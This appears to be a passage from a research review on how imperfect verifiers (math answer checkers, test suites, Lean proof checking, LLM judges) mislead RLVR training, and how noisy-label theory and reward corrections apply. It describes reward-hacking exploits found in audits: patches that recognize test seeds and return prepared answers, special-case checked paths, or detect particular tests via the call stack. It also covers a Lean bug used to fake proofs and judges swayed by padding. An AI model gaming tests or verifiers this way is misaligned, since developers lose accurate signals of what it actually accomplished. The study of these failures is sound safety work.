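Rewarding a model's existing mistakes can lower its accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced correct reference answers in mathematics with the model's own wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when the study did this for 10% of the problems and by 9.8 points when it did so for all of them. But a wrong reference answer also makes the verifier reject correct responses, which MBPP's weak tests usually still accept. With those tests, the model can therefore still earn rewards for correct programs, except on tasks it almost never solves.

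Zhang's evidence comes from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters writing short functions. The 800-step runs used the same 250 training tasks, so they don't show what would happen with other tasks. Zhang says exploitation might still appear with larger models and longer tasks. *SpecBench* (2026), a study of coding agents on long tasks, measures the gap between an agent's results on visible tests and on held-out ones. Adding visible tests narrowed the gap on some tasks but widened it by 25 points on one that involved writing a C compiler, so better test coverage may not be enough when the work is hard.

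More capable models may also start out with different mistakes. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined patches that had passed their tests and that developers then used to train a 32-billion-parameter coding agent. One patch recognized the random seeds used by the tests and returned answers from a prepared table. Another made an exception for the exact path that a test checked. Rajan makes no claim about how such patches affect training. But if a model writes code like this before reinforcement learning begins, weak tests can reward an exploit without the policy having to discover it during training.

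## Are the errors of real verifiers random?

The errors of real verifiers are mostly not random. Answer checkers, test suites and proof checkers are usually deterministic programs, so they repeat the same mistake whenever they grade the same response, and audits show that these mistakes cluster around particular notations, tasks or statements. A language model judge can give the same response different verdicts, but its mistakes also depend on features of the response. Some of these errors depend on the problem, which the policy can't choose, and others depend on how the policy writes its response.

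### Correct answers in the wrong notation

A checker for mathematics usually extracts the final answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the answer key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on responses from a strong open model, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. More than 99% of the answers that each checker accepted were correct. But the checkers accepted as few as 78% of the correct answers on a difficult problem set, and the figure fell below 60% on general science questions. For instance, a rule-based checker may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes".

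The 99% figure is compatible with an FPR above 1%. If four in five responses are correct and the checker accepts 86% of those, an FPR of about 3.5% makes only 1% of its acceptances wrong.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied only rejections. They had two language models regrade 226,000 responses that one rule-based checker had marked wrong. Both models judged 38.5% of them correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting, such as a missing space, and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, so it isn't an FNR.

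*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests which answer forms cause rejections by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a final period. Any rejection of a rewritten answer must be a mistake, so nobody has to judge it. The paper scores each of four checkers only on the forms that checker is meant to handle.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
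|---|---|---|
| String comparison after clean-up | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50%) |
| String, then numeric, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Unreduced expressions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

The last two rows show the same software library with different settings, yet the two versions gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. The checker in the second row rejected no equivalent answers, but it crashed on 12.7% of them. A crash has the same effect as a rejection if the training code gives it no reward.

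These percentages describe artificial rewrites, and a model may rarely write the forms that cause errors. In a separate study, Xin applied four rule-based checkers to 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The checkers ranged from exact matching to one that allows for different number formats. Switching from one checker to another changed the sign of any advantage in at most 0.83% of the groups. Xin didn't use the same four checkers that were tested on the rewrites, but the result suggests that a large gap on rewrites can nearly vanish on the output of a model that mostly writes clean answers.

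Models also format their answers differently, so the same checker can reject far more correct answers from one model than from another. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, used exact matching to grade answers to the same 80 problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. It rejected 64.2% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers in Japanese, compared with 12.2% in English and 7.3% in Chinese. In 307 of the 308 rejected Japanese answers, the model had put angle brackets around the number. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the largest share of correct answers rejected in English, about 34% each, mainly because they added formatting marks. By contrast, on a set of artificial answer variants, exact matching failed almost equally often in all three languages.

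A policy could avoid these rejections by leaving out the brackets, but it may not learn to do so quickly. In a small training run with a rule-based reward, evaluated on only 17 prompts, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 73.5%, but the gap between languages in exact-match errors widened slightly.

Exact matching accepted no wrong answers in that study, but more flexible checkers sometimes do. The second checker in the table treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct value was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer from 10,000 upward. The audit-wide average of 16.0% describes neither range. The policy can't control how large the correct answer is, but on problems with large answers it earns no extra reward for getting the last digits right. In Egashira and colleagues' decimal sums, a tolerance of 0.01% was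 enough to leave an instruction-tuned model on a plateau.

Parsing errors can have a similar effect. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that dropped the exponent when it read a², so it could treat a and a² as the same. The answer key can also be wrong, in which case even a perfect comparison rejects every correct response and accepts one particular wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi mention a study that found annotation errors in 62% of sampled problems about writing database queries.

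### Gaps in test suites

Rajan measured how many programming tasks have gaps in their tests by trying to exploit those gaps. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. For each task, a language model proposed up to three patches intended to pass the tests without fixing the problem. Rajan ran the tests, then compared how each passing patch and the reference fix behaved on several inputs.

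| Model writing the patches | Tasks accepting a patch that differs from the reference fix | Tasks where it differs on a case the problem report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The third column is the stricter measure, because a patch that differs only elsewhere may be a valid alternative. The sample was small, with 49 tasks from two projects. In R2E-Gym, a set of tasks built for training, 2 to 4 of 16 tasks accepted a wrong patch.

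An earlier version of the study gave 28.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Rajan later found that three of the supposedly exploitable tasks had accepted only the reference fix, which the model had submitted as an exploit. When the model couldn't see the reference, 31% of the patches that passed were the reference fix, because the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct one.

These rates measure what a determined attacker can find, which may be more than a policy happens to find during training. Rajan also checked 873 accepted patches that developers had used to train a coding agent. About 19% gave a different result from the reference fix on a case in the problem report, but a language model reviewer judged only 6.9% to be wrong. The share judged wrong was 5.4% in a second training set and 2.3% in a third. So a test suite can have a gap that ordinary attempts seldom hit.

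Some of the accepted patches, such as one that returned the exact string a test expected, would be useless on any other task. Another patch checked the call stack for particular tests and behaved differently if it found them. The test names change from task to task, but a policy could learn this method and use it on many tasks.

Test suites also reject correct work. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. Adding tests can make this worse. Rajan had a language model write new tests to catch wrong patches that the existing suites accepted. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 failed the reference fix, for reasons such as a wrong import path or an expected value that contradicted the documentation. Adding these tests unchecked would have made the suites reject every correct patch.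 Running each new test on the reference fix catches this problem, but it doesn't catch tests that are too weak. A model judged that 42 tests, which had passed this check or came from similar runs, would each block a particular wrong patch, but 16 of them let it through.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

In formal mathematics, the policy writes a proof in a language that a computer can check. The kernel, the core of the proof assistant Lean, accepts a proof only if it establishes the given formal statement, but the kernel can't determine whether that statement expresses the original problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems including duplicates. Automatic checks flagged 4,833 possible defects and proved that 398 of them were real.

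Many defects come from conventions that differ from ordinary mathematics. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 in the natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. One combinatorics problem was about the smallest period of a sequence, and its translation assumed that no smaller number was a period. But the formal definition always counted zero as a period, so the assumptions contradicted each other and any conclusion followed from them.

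Other mistranslations make a statement impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected 20 such problems, and two proving models failed to solve any of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. During training, a policy would learn nothing from an unprovable statement, but a statement that is too weak would reward it for proving something easier. Aristotle, an AI system for formal proofs, solved a version of Erdős Problem 124 that was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

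A faulty statement affects only its own problem, but a bug in the proof software can affect many. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the search command "apply?" could report success without producing a proof that the kernel had checked in the normal way. At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, on two benchmarks, relied on this bug. The bug is closer to the word "Certainly" than to a missing unit test, because a policy could try the same command on any problem. The audit covers benchmarks, so it doesn't show how often such errors earn rewards in training.

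### Judges that respond to style

Language models that grade answers tend to accept too much. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J was therefore about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the language model. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, 60% to 65% of the three best judges' mistakes were wrong acceptances. The correct answers these judges rejected in competition mathematics often used unusual notation or an unconventional derivation.

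Gupta and Joshi cite an exception, a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a program or a language model.

Judges also respond to features that don't affect whether an answer is correct. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists earlier findings that judges favor longer answers and their own output, and that invented references and elaborate formatting sway them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on pairs of answers. The stronger judges were less biased, but none was free of bias. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of the weakest judge's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the strongest judges' verdicts. A measure of bias toward answers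 with generic padding fell from 0.55 to about 0.13 with stronger judges.

The order of responses can't matter when a judge grades one response at a time, as it usually does in RLVR. But a policy can add padding, references or formatting to its answer to any problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a model that scores individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, which means that much of the gain had come from wording.

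### Errors within a group

If a verifier's errors depend on the form of the answer, it should often misjudge several responses to the same prompt. In the groups of eight from Qwen2.5-1.5B, Xin estimated a correlation of 0.53 between the errors within a group. By a standard formula from survey statistics, eight responses then provide as much information about verifier error as

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

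independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.09 for those with trailing spaces, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A likely reason is that a stray space comes and goes between attempts, while the problem itself determines whether the answer contains a square root.

Xin cautions that prompts also differ in difficulty, which could produce a correlation even if the errors were random. Suppose a verifier randomly rejects 20% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, and the policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the others. All the errors then fall on the solved prompts, which gives a correlation of 0.11. If the policy solved a quarter of the prompts instead, the verifier would have to reject about 60% of correct answers for the correlation to reach 0.53. Difficulty alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the result, unless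 the calculation also counted some of the policy's mistakes as verifier errors. It may have, because Xin used verdicts and answer keys, not the human labels of correctness that the study used elsewhere.

False negatives that occur together also differ from the whole-group flips that Plesner and colleagues tested. If the verifier rejects all eight responses, including the correct ones, the group's advantages become zero instead of changing sign.

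### Error rates that change with the policy

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models grade each other's solutions without an answer key. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its FPR rose from 32% to 83%. Its J on the stronger model's solutions could be at most 0.17, even if it accepted every correct one.

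The weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other visible errors. The stronger ones tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looked sound. The judges' wrong rejections depended more on the problem. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judges rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Judges often worked out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems that answer was more likely to be wrong.

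Rule-based checkers also did worse with stronger models, because they rejected more correct answers. Huang and colleagues attribute this to problems that only the stronger models can solve, which have answers that are harder for the rules to match. As a policy improves, it could therefore get more false negatives from a rule-based checker and more false positives from a judge without an answer key.

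But both studies compared different models rather than following one model through training. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured this kind of drift during reinforcement learning for verifiers that use a reference answer. Xu and colleagues come closest to measuring it. In their training runs, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of rollouts on average, and the share of prompts with at least one wrong rejection rose to about half. However, that share is cumulative, so it can't fall, and its rise doesn't show that the FNR increased.

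Measuring drift is difficult even with fresh samples from the policy. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) considers tasks with several requirements, where a verifier checks only one of them. Early in training, many responses fail that requirement, so the verifier separates good responses from bad ones well. Once the policy almost always meets it, most remaining failures come from the other requirements. The verifier's verdicts then predict overall success less well, even though it is as accurate as before on the requirement it checks. A trainer who mistakes this for a decline in the verifier and retrains it on the new samples may make it worse at checking that requirement.

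## How far noisy-label theory carries over to reinforcement learning

The idea that a learner can tolerate many wrong verdicts comes from the theory of supervised learning, in which a program infers a rule from labeled examples. Theorists have known since the 1980s that the program can find the right rule even if almost half the labels are wrong, provided every label is equally likely to be wrong. If an adversary chooses the errors, a few percent can be too many. Methods for correcting verifier errors in RLVR start by assuming that errors are evenly spread, but audits of real verifiers seldom find this.

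### Errors spread evenly over the examples

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who is learning to recognize smugglers on sight. During training, the official searches every traveler and notes the result. Each search gives the wrong result with the same probability η, which is below ½. The official has a finite list of possible rules, one of which is exactly right, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest results.

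A rule that misjudges a share d of travelers disagrees with a search result when the rule is wrong and the search is right, or the other way around:

disagreement = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The right rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share η of the results, and every other rule disagrees with more. If η is 40%, the right rule disagrees with 40% of the results, and a rule that misjudges 10% of travelers disagrees with 42%. Without errors, the figures would be zero and 10%. The errors multiply the gap by 1 − 2η, which shrinks it from ten percentage points to two.

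The number of examples needed to tell two frequencies apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, so Angluin and Laird's bound grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the error rate. An error rate of 20% multiplies the bound by about 2.8, a rate of 40% by 25, and a rate of 45% by 100.

For a verifier that flips a share η of its verdicts, J = 1 − 2η, so the number of examples needed grows as 1/J². In the law of Rad and colleagues, training time grows only as 1/J in the best case. The two differ because the law describes the average update and leaves out sampling noise, which matters more as the average update gets smaller.

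The official doesn't need to know η in advance. The right rule disagrees with a share η of the results and every other rule disagrees with more, so the lowest disagreement rate on the list is an estimate of η. This works because every traveler's result is equally likely to be wrong.

Class-conditional noise is slightly more general, with one error rate for positive examples and another for negative ones, like a verifier with a constant FNR and FPR. Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 that a learner that knows both rates can adjust its loss function so that the average loss on noisy labels equals the average loss on clean ones. With enough data, training then leads to the same rule as clean labels would. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) builds on this result.

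### Errors that depend on the example

Some travelers may be harder to search than others, so error rates can vary from one example to the next. Under Massart noise, each example x has its own error rate η(x), but all the rates stay below a fixed limit that is itself below ½. The right rule still has the lowest expected disagreement with the labels. It disagrees with the label on x with probability η(x), while any rule that differs from it there disagrees with probability 1 − η(x), which is larger. So a learner with enough examples and computing time can still find the right rule, even though no single pair of error rates describes the noise.

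This guarantee fails when the error rate exceeds ½ on some examples, even if the average is below ½. Angluin and Laird give a small case with two kinds of example, a and b, both of which are truly positive. Kind a makes up 10% of the examples and is mislabeled 60% of the time. Kind b makes up the other 90% and is mislabeled 48% of the time. The correct rule, which calls both kinds positive, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, which is the average error rate. A rule that calls only b positive disagrees with 47.2%, so a learner that minimizes disagreements would become more likely to choose the wrong rule as it got more data.

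A deterministic verifier either always judges a given response correctly or always misjudges it, so its error rate η(x) on that response is 0 or 1. A single misjudged response is enough to violate the Massart condition. The theory's recovery guarantees therefore don't cover most answer checkers and test suites, however low their FPR.

In supervised learning, breaking the condition doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy much. The wrong rule in Angluin and Laird's example fails only on kind a, so it is still right 90% of the time. If the learner can choose from a rich enough set of rules, it makes mistakes only on the examples whose labels are mostly wrong.

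### Errors chosen by an adversary

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) study worst-case errors. With probability η, an adversary replaces the next example with any example and label it chooses. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of examples and the learner's internal state.

Suppose two rules differ only on a share ε of the examples. Genuine examples from this disputed region arrive at a rate of (1 − η)ε. If the adversary inserts the same examples with the opposite label at the same rate, the two rules fit the data equally well. This takes an error rate of η = (1 − η)ε, or

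η = ε/(1 + ε)

A learner that must be at least 95% accurate can tolerate less than about 4.8% malicious errors. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, this limit holds however many examples the learner has, and the number of examples needed grows rapidly as the error rate approaches it. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts this with evenly spread errors, under which many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy.

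| Noise model | Where the errors fall | What the learner can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Same rate below ½ for every example | The right rule, from about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples |
| Class-conditional noise | One rate for positive examples, another for negative ones, with a sum below 1 | The right rule, if the learner knows or can estimate the rates |
| Massart noise | Rates differ by example but stay below a limit under ½ | The right rule, with enough examples and computing time |
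| General instance-dependent noise | Rates may exceed ½ on some examples | The best fit to the noisy labels, which may be a different rule |
| Malicious noise | An adversary replaces a share η of the examples | In the worst case, no rule with an error below about η/(1 − η) |

### A reward with the right average

The correction for class-conditional noise is simple when rewards are 0 or 1. Since wrong responses earn the FPR on average and correct ones earn J more, subtracting the FPR and dividing by J gives a reward that averages 0 for wrong responses and 1 for correct ones:

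corrected reward = (r − FPR)/J

Suppose the FPR is 0.1 and the FNR is 0.2, so that J is 0.7. An acceptance is then worth 0.9/0.7 = 1.286, and a rejection is worth −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. The verifier accepts a correct response 80% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, so the averages are

correct: 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1
wrong: 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0

The corrected reward is right on average but more variable. If both error rates are 40%, an accepted response gets a reward of 3 and a rejected one gets −2, so a single verdict gives very little information about the response. The rewards grow in magnitude without limit as J approaches zero.

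Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, applied this correction from supervised learning to reinforcement learning. They prove that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, still converges to the best policy when it uses corrected rewards. For 0/1 rewards, their upper bound on the number of samples grows as 1/J², as does Angluin and Laird's. On five Atari games, the correction raised PPO's average score by 84.6% when 10% of rewards were wrong and by 80.8% when 30% were.

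Subtracting the FPR can matter more in a game than in RLVR. If false positives add a little reward to each step of a game, an agent can get more reward by prolonging the game. In RLVR the verifier usually gives one verdict per response, so false positives add the same constant to every response and favor none of them. Games can also have more than two levels of reward. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) considers noise that scrambles these levels so badly that the policy with the highest noisy reward is no longer the best one.

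Wang, Liu and Li also estimate the error rates during training. They collect repeated rewards for the same action in the same state, use them to infer the true reward, and count how often the observed reward differs from it. This works only if the errors vary between observations. If an answer checker rejects the correct answer "1/2" every time, the method will infer the wrong reward and count no errors.

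### Backward and forward corrections

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives two corrections for RLVR. The backward correction is the corrected reward above and needs both error rates. The forward correction changes the weight of each response in the update so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier. It needs only the false negative rate.

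The FNR alone is enough to choose weights that average zero for a correct response. With an FNR of 0.2, we can give an acceptance a weight of +0.2 and a rejection −0.8, so the average for a correct response is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the FPR is 0.1, the average for a wrong response is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. The gap between the two averages is J, and the FPR affects only the size of that gap. Because the method never divides by J, the weights stay small even with a poor verifier. Cai and colleagues found that the forward version converged faster and was more stable under heavy noise.

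A trainer can estimate the FNR by having a second checker review rejected responses. Cai and colleagues use a small language model for this, and Gupta and Joshi report that it regrades about 10% of the rejections. They also report that when false negatives depended on the answer's format, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points. In one case, uncorrected noise also hurt performance outside the training task, as Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

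El Mansouri and colleagues use the backward correction but pay more attention to how GRPO scales its advantages. For Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, they correct each reward and subtract the group mean. For ordinary GRPO, they also replace the standard deviation of the observed rewards with an estimate of what it would be with a perfect verifier. They get this estimate by subtracting the variance that random errors would add from the variance of the corrected rewards.

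They first tested the method with artificial random errors. Correction raised accuracy in all 16 comparisons with Dr. GRPO, by 0.5 to 15.5 points. They then used reward models as verifiers, turning each model's score into a verdict of 0 or 1. The tasks came from GSM8K (school mathematics) and APPS (programming).

| Task and reward model | FPR | FNR | Policy | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
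|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| APPS, RM-Mistral-7B | 53% | 23.3% | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

Before training, El Mansouri and colleagues measured the two error rates on a fifth of the data, then used the same rates for every prompt. They made wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones or adding bugs to correct code. The 2.0% false positive rate for AceMath-7B-RM is therefore how often it accepted these altered answers, and it may accept the policy's own mistakes more often.

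### What the group mean removes

Both corrections shift the raw reward by a constant, multiply it by a constant, or both. In the example, the forward correction subtracts 0.8 from the raw reward, and the backward correction subtracts 0.1 and divides the result by 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes any constant shift. The forward weights then become the ordinary advantages before scaling, and the backward rewards become those advantages multiplied by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, this factor cancels, and neither correction has any effect.

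Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues avoid this cancellation by applying their corrections after the normalization. Egashira and colleagues nevertheless describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. A comparison with uncorrected training at a higher learning rate would show how much of the improvement comes from that change.

El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of error rates for all prompts, so for Dr. GRPO their correction multiplies every advantage by exactly 1/J. Their analysis of estimation errors proves that using the wrong rates only rescales the update, as long as the estimated J is positive. This supports the same reading, since it implies that using the right rates only sets the scale.

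The scale of the reward still matters when training includes a KL penalty. Multiplying the reward by 1/J without changing the penalty is equivalent to keeping the uncorrected reward, multiplying the penalty by J, and multiplying the learning rate by 1/J. With an optimizer such as Adam, which largely cancels changes in the overall size of the gradient, the weaker penalty may be the main remaining effect. El Mansouri and colleagues trained with a KL penalty and show that, when the penalty is fixed, random errors lower the accuracy at which the policy settles. Their correction may help mostly by restoring the balance between reward and penalty.

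This can't explain every gain. With Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, three of the corrected runs beat the run with a perfect verifier by 2.8 to 5.4 points, whereas an exact correction should only match it on average. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the noise and correction together act as regularization, which can help a model generalize. The gains could also be due to chance, since the study is among those that Gupta and Joshi list as resting their central results on a single seed or a single policy-judge pair.

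One comparison by El Mansouri and colleagues suggests how large chance differences between runs can be. They trained Qwen3-0.6B using ordinary GRPO with corrected rewards but without the new estimate of the standard deviation. They point out that GRPO's scaling cancels this correction, so the run should be equivalent to an uncorrected one. With one reward model, its accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 76.5% for the uncorrected run. If the two updates are the same, this 3.7-point drop must come mostly from variation between runs, though El Mansouri and colleagues take it as confirmation that both parts of the correction are necessary. The full correction's gains in this experiment were smaller, at 2.7 and 2.8 points.

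With the new standard deviation, the correction for ordinary GRPO acts as a separate step size for each prompt, which can magnify a single wrong verdict. If all eight responses to a prompt are wrong and the verifier accepts one, ordinary GRPO gives that response an advantage of +2.65, as in the earlier example. With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, the estimated clean standard deviation is only about 0.26, and the corrected advantage is about +4.85. These increases average out if the verifier's errors are redrawn at each grading, but not if the errors persist.

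### An exploit after correction

Suppose the verifier still has an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2 on average, but now accepts every response that contains "Certainly". After correction, a response with the word always receives a reward of 1.286. A correct response without it receives 1.286 when the verifier accepts it and −0.143 when it doesn't, which averages 1. The exploit therefore receives a higher average reward than a correct answer without the word.

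The trigger already earned more reward than correct answers before the correction, at 1 compared with 0.8, and the correction widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.286. In the replicator model, a trigger that starts out 200 times rarer than correct answers would catch up with them after about 19 time units instead of 26. The policy also learns the task faster by the same factor, so the order of events doesn't change. Under a KL penalty, the correction shifts the policy's final balance toward the exploit, because the penalty has less weight relative to the reward.

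Better estimates of the error rates wouldn't solve this problem. Among responses that contain "Certainly", the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so J is zero and the formula would require dividing by zero. Adjusting the verdicts can't show which of these answers are right, so the trainer would need another way to check them. According to Gupta and Joshi, neither Cai and colleagues nor El Mansouri and colleagues tested their methods on an exploitable false positive.

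### A learner that writes its own examples

In the noisy-label setting, the learner doesn't affect which examples it sees. If the labels for one kind of example are usually wrong, the learner will learn to misclassify that kind, but its share of the examples will stay the same. Angluin and Laird's analysis assumes that errors affect only the labels and leave the distribution of examples unchanged, and their fast learning method for logical formulas relies on the same assumption.

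If a supervised learner's training data includes a mislabeled kind of example that makes up 0.1% of the data, its accuracy can fall by about 0.1 percentage points, provided its mistakes stay confined to that kind. In RLVR, the policy generates its own training examples, and each update changes which ones it generates next. In the earlier three-part model of a policy, a trigger that started at 0.1% of the output grew to 99%.

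Classifiers and policies also have different goals. A classifier has to label every example it meets, so it does best by agreeing with the labels overall. A policy can stop writing most kinds of response and keep only those that earn the most reward, so the damage from verifier errors depends on the highest acceptance rate among its mistakes, as in the three-part model. Under Massart noise, no mistake could earn more on average than a correct answer, because the verifier would accept every wrong response less than half the time and every correct one more than half the time.

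Even the adversary in Kearns and Li's model can corrupt only a fixed share of the examples. They conclude that a learner can compensate for any kind of error if the error rate reliably stays low. In RLVR, nothing automatically keeps the error rate low, and it can rise as the policy changes, even without an adversary.

But a policy's control over its examples can also protect it from wrong labels. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label affects RLVR only if the policy can produce a response that matches it. Suppose the answer key for a problem wrongly gives 417. A model trained to imitate the key would learn to write 417. In RLVR, if the policy never answers 417, the verifier rejects all its responses, so the policy learns nothing from the problem, even when its answer is right.

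The protection disappears when the wrong key matches a mistake the policy often makes. The verifier then accepts that mistake and rejects the right answer, so J can be negative on that problem even though it is positive across the dataset. A correction based on the overall error rates still leaves the update in the wrong direction on that problem. This may be why, in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), the forward correction failed on keys made from a model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

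## Do false positives cost more than false negatives?

Youden's index counts both kinds of error equally. An FPR of 5% alone lowers J to 0.95, and so does an FNR of 5%. But the two errors affect training differently on a hard prompt, where few or none of the responses in a group are correct. If all eight responses are wrong and the verifier accepts one, training reinforces only that mistake, with the advantage of +2.65 calculated earlier. If one of the eight is correct and the verifier rejects it, all eight rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

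On an easy prompt, a false negative has more effect than a false positive. If seven of eight responses are correct and the verifier also accepts the incorrect one, every advantage is zero. If all eight are correct and the verifier rejects one, that response gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38. This strongly discourages a correct response, but the seven responses that become more probable are also correct, so the error is less serious than a false positive on a hard prompt.

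### When right answers are rare

Suppose 2% of the policy's responses are correct, and the verifier has an FPR of 2% and an FNR of zero. Out of 10,000 responses, it accepts all 200 correct ones and 196 of the 9,800 wrong ones. About half of the rewards go to wrong responses, even though J is 0.98. A verifier with an FNR of 2% and no false positives would have the same J, but it would reject four correct responses and reward no wrong ones. Even if its FNR were 50%, all 100 responses it rewarded would be correct.

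If c is the share of responses that are correct, the number of wrong answers rewarded for each right one is

((1 − c)/c) · FPR/(1 − FNR)

The first factor is 49 when 2% of responses are correct, 4 when 20% are, and 1 when half are. With the same FPR of 2%, wrong answers therefore receive about 7% of the rewards when accuracy is 20%, and about 2% when it is 50%.

In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) checked how often public tests for programming problems gave the right verdict on programs by Qwen3-4B. The tests accepted 9% of the wrong programs on one problem set, CodeContests, and 12% on another, TACO. But 21% of the accepted programs were wrong on CodeContests, compared with 65% on TACO. Most of this gap comes from the difficulty of the problems, not the small difference in FPR, since the figures imply that about 25% of the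 model's programs were correct on CodeContests and only 6% on TACO.

### Learning speed under random errors

The asymmetry can arise even when a policy can't exploit the verifier's errors. Under Rad and colleagues' law, the errors multiply the speed of learning by J · √(p(1 − p))/σ(p), where p is the share of wrong responses and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. The table gives this factor for two verifiers, both with a J of 0.95.

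| Correct responses | Speed with an FPR of 5% | Speed with an FNR of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 97% |
| 10% | 81% | 97% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 90% | 97% | 81% |
| 99% | 97% | 40% |

The difference comes from the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by to compute advantages. When 1% of responses are correct, a perfect verifier accepts 1% of them, and the standard deviation is 0.10. An FPR of 5% raises the share accepted to about 6% and the standard deviation to 0.24, which shrinks the advantage of a correct response. An FNR of 5% lowers the share accepted from 1% to 0.95%, which barely changes the standard deviation. On nearly solved prompts, rejections are rare, so false negatives have the larger effect.

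The law assumes groups large enough for their averages to match those of the policy. Smaller groups weaken the asymmetry. With groups of eight and 1% of responses correct, the average speed is 89% with an FPR of 5% and 95% with an FNR of 5%. False positives slow learning less here because most groups that contain a correct response contain no false positive, so the correct response keeps its full advantage.

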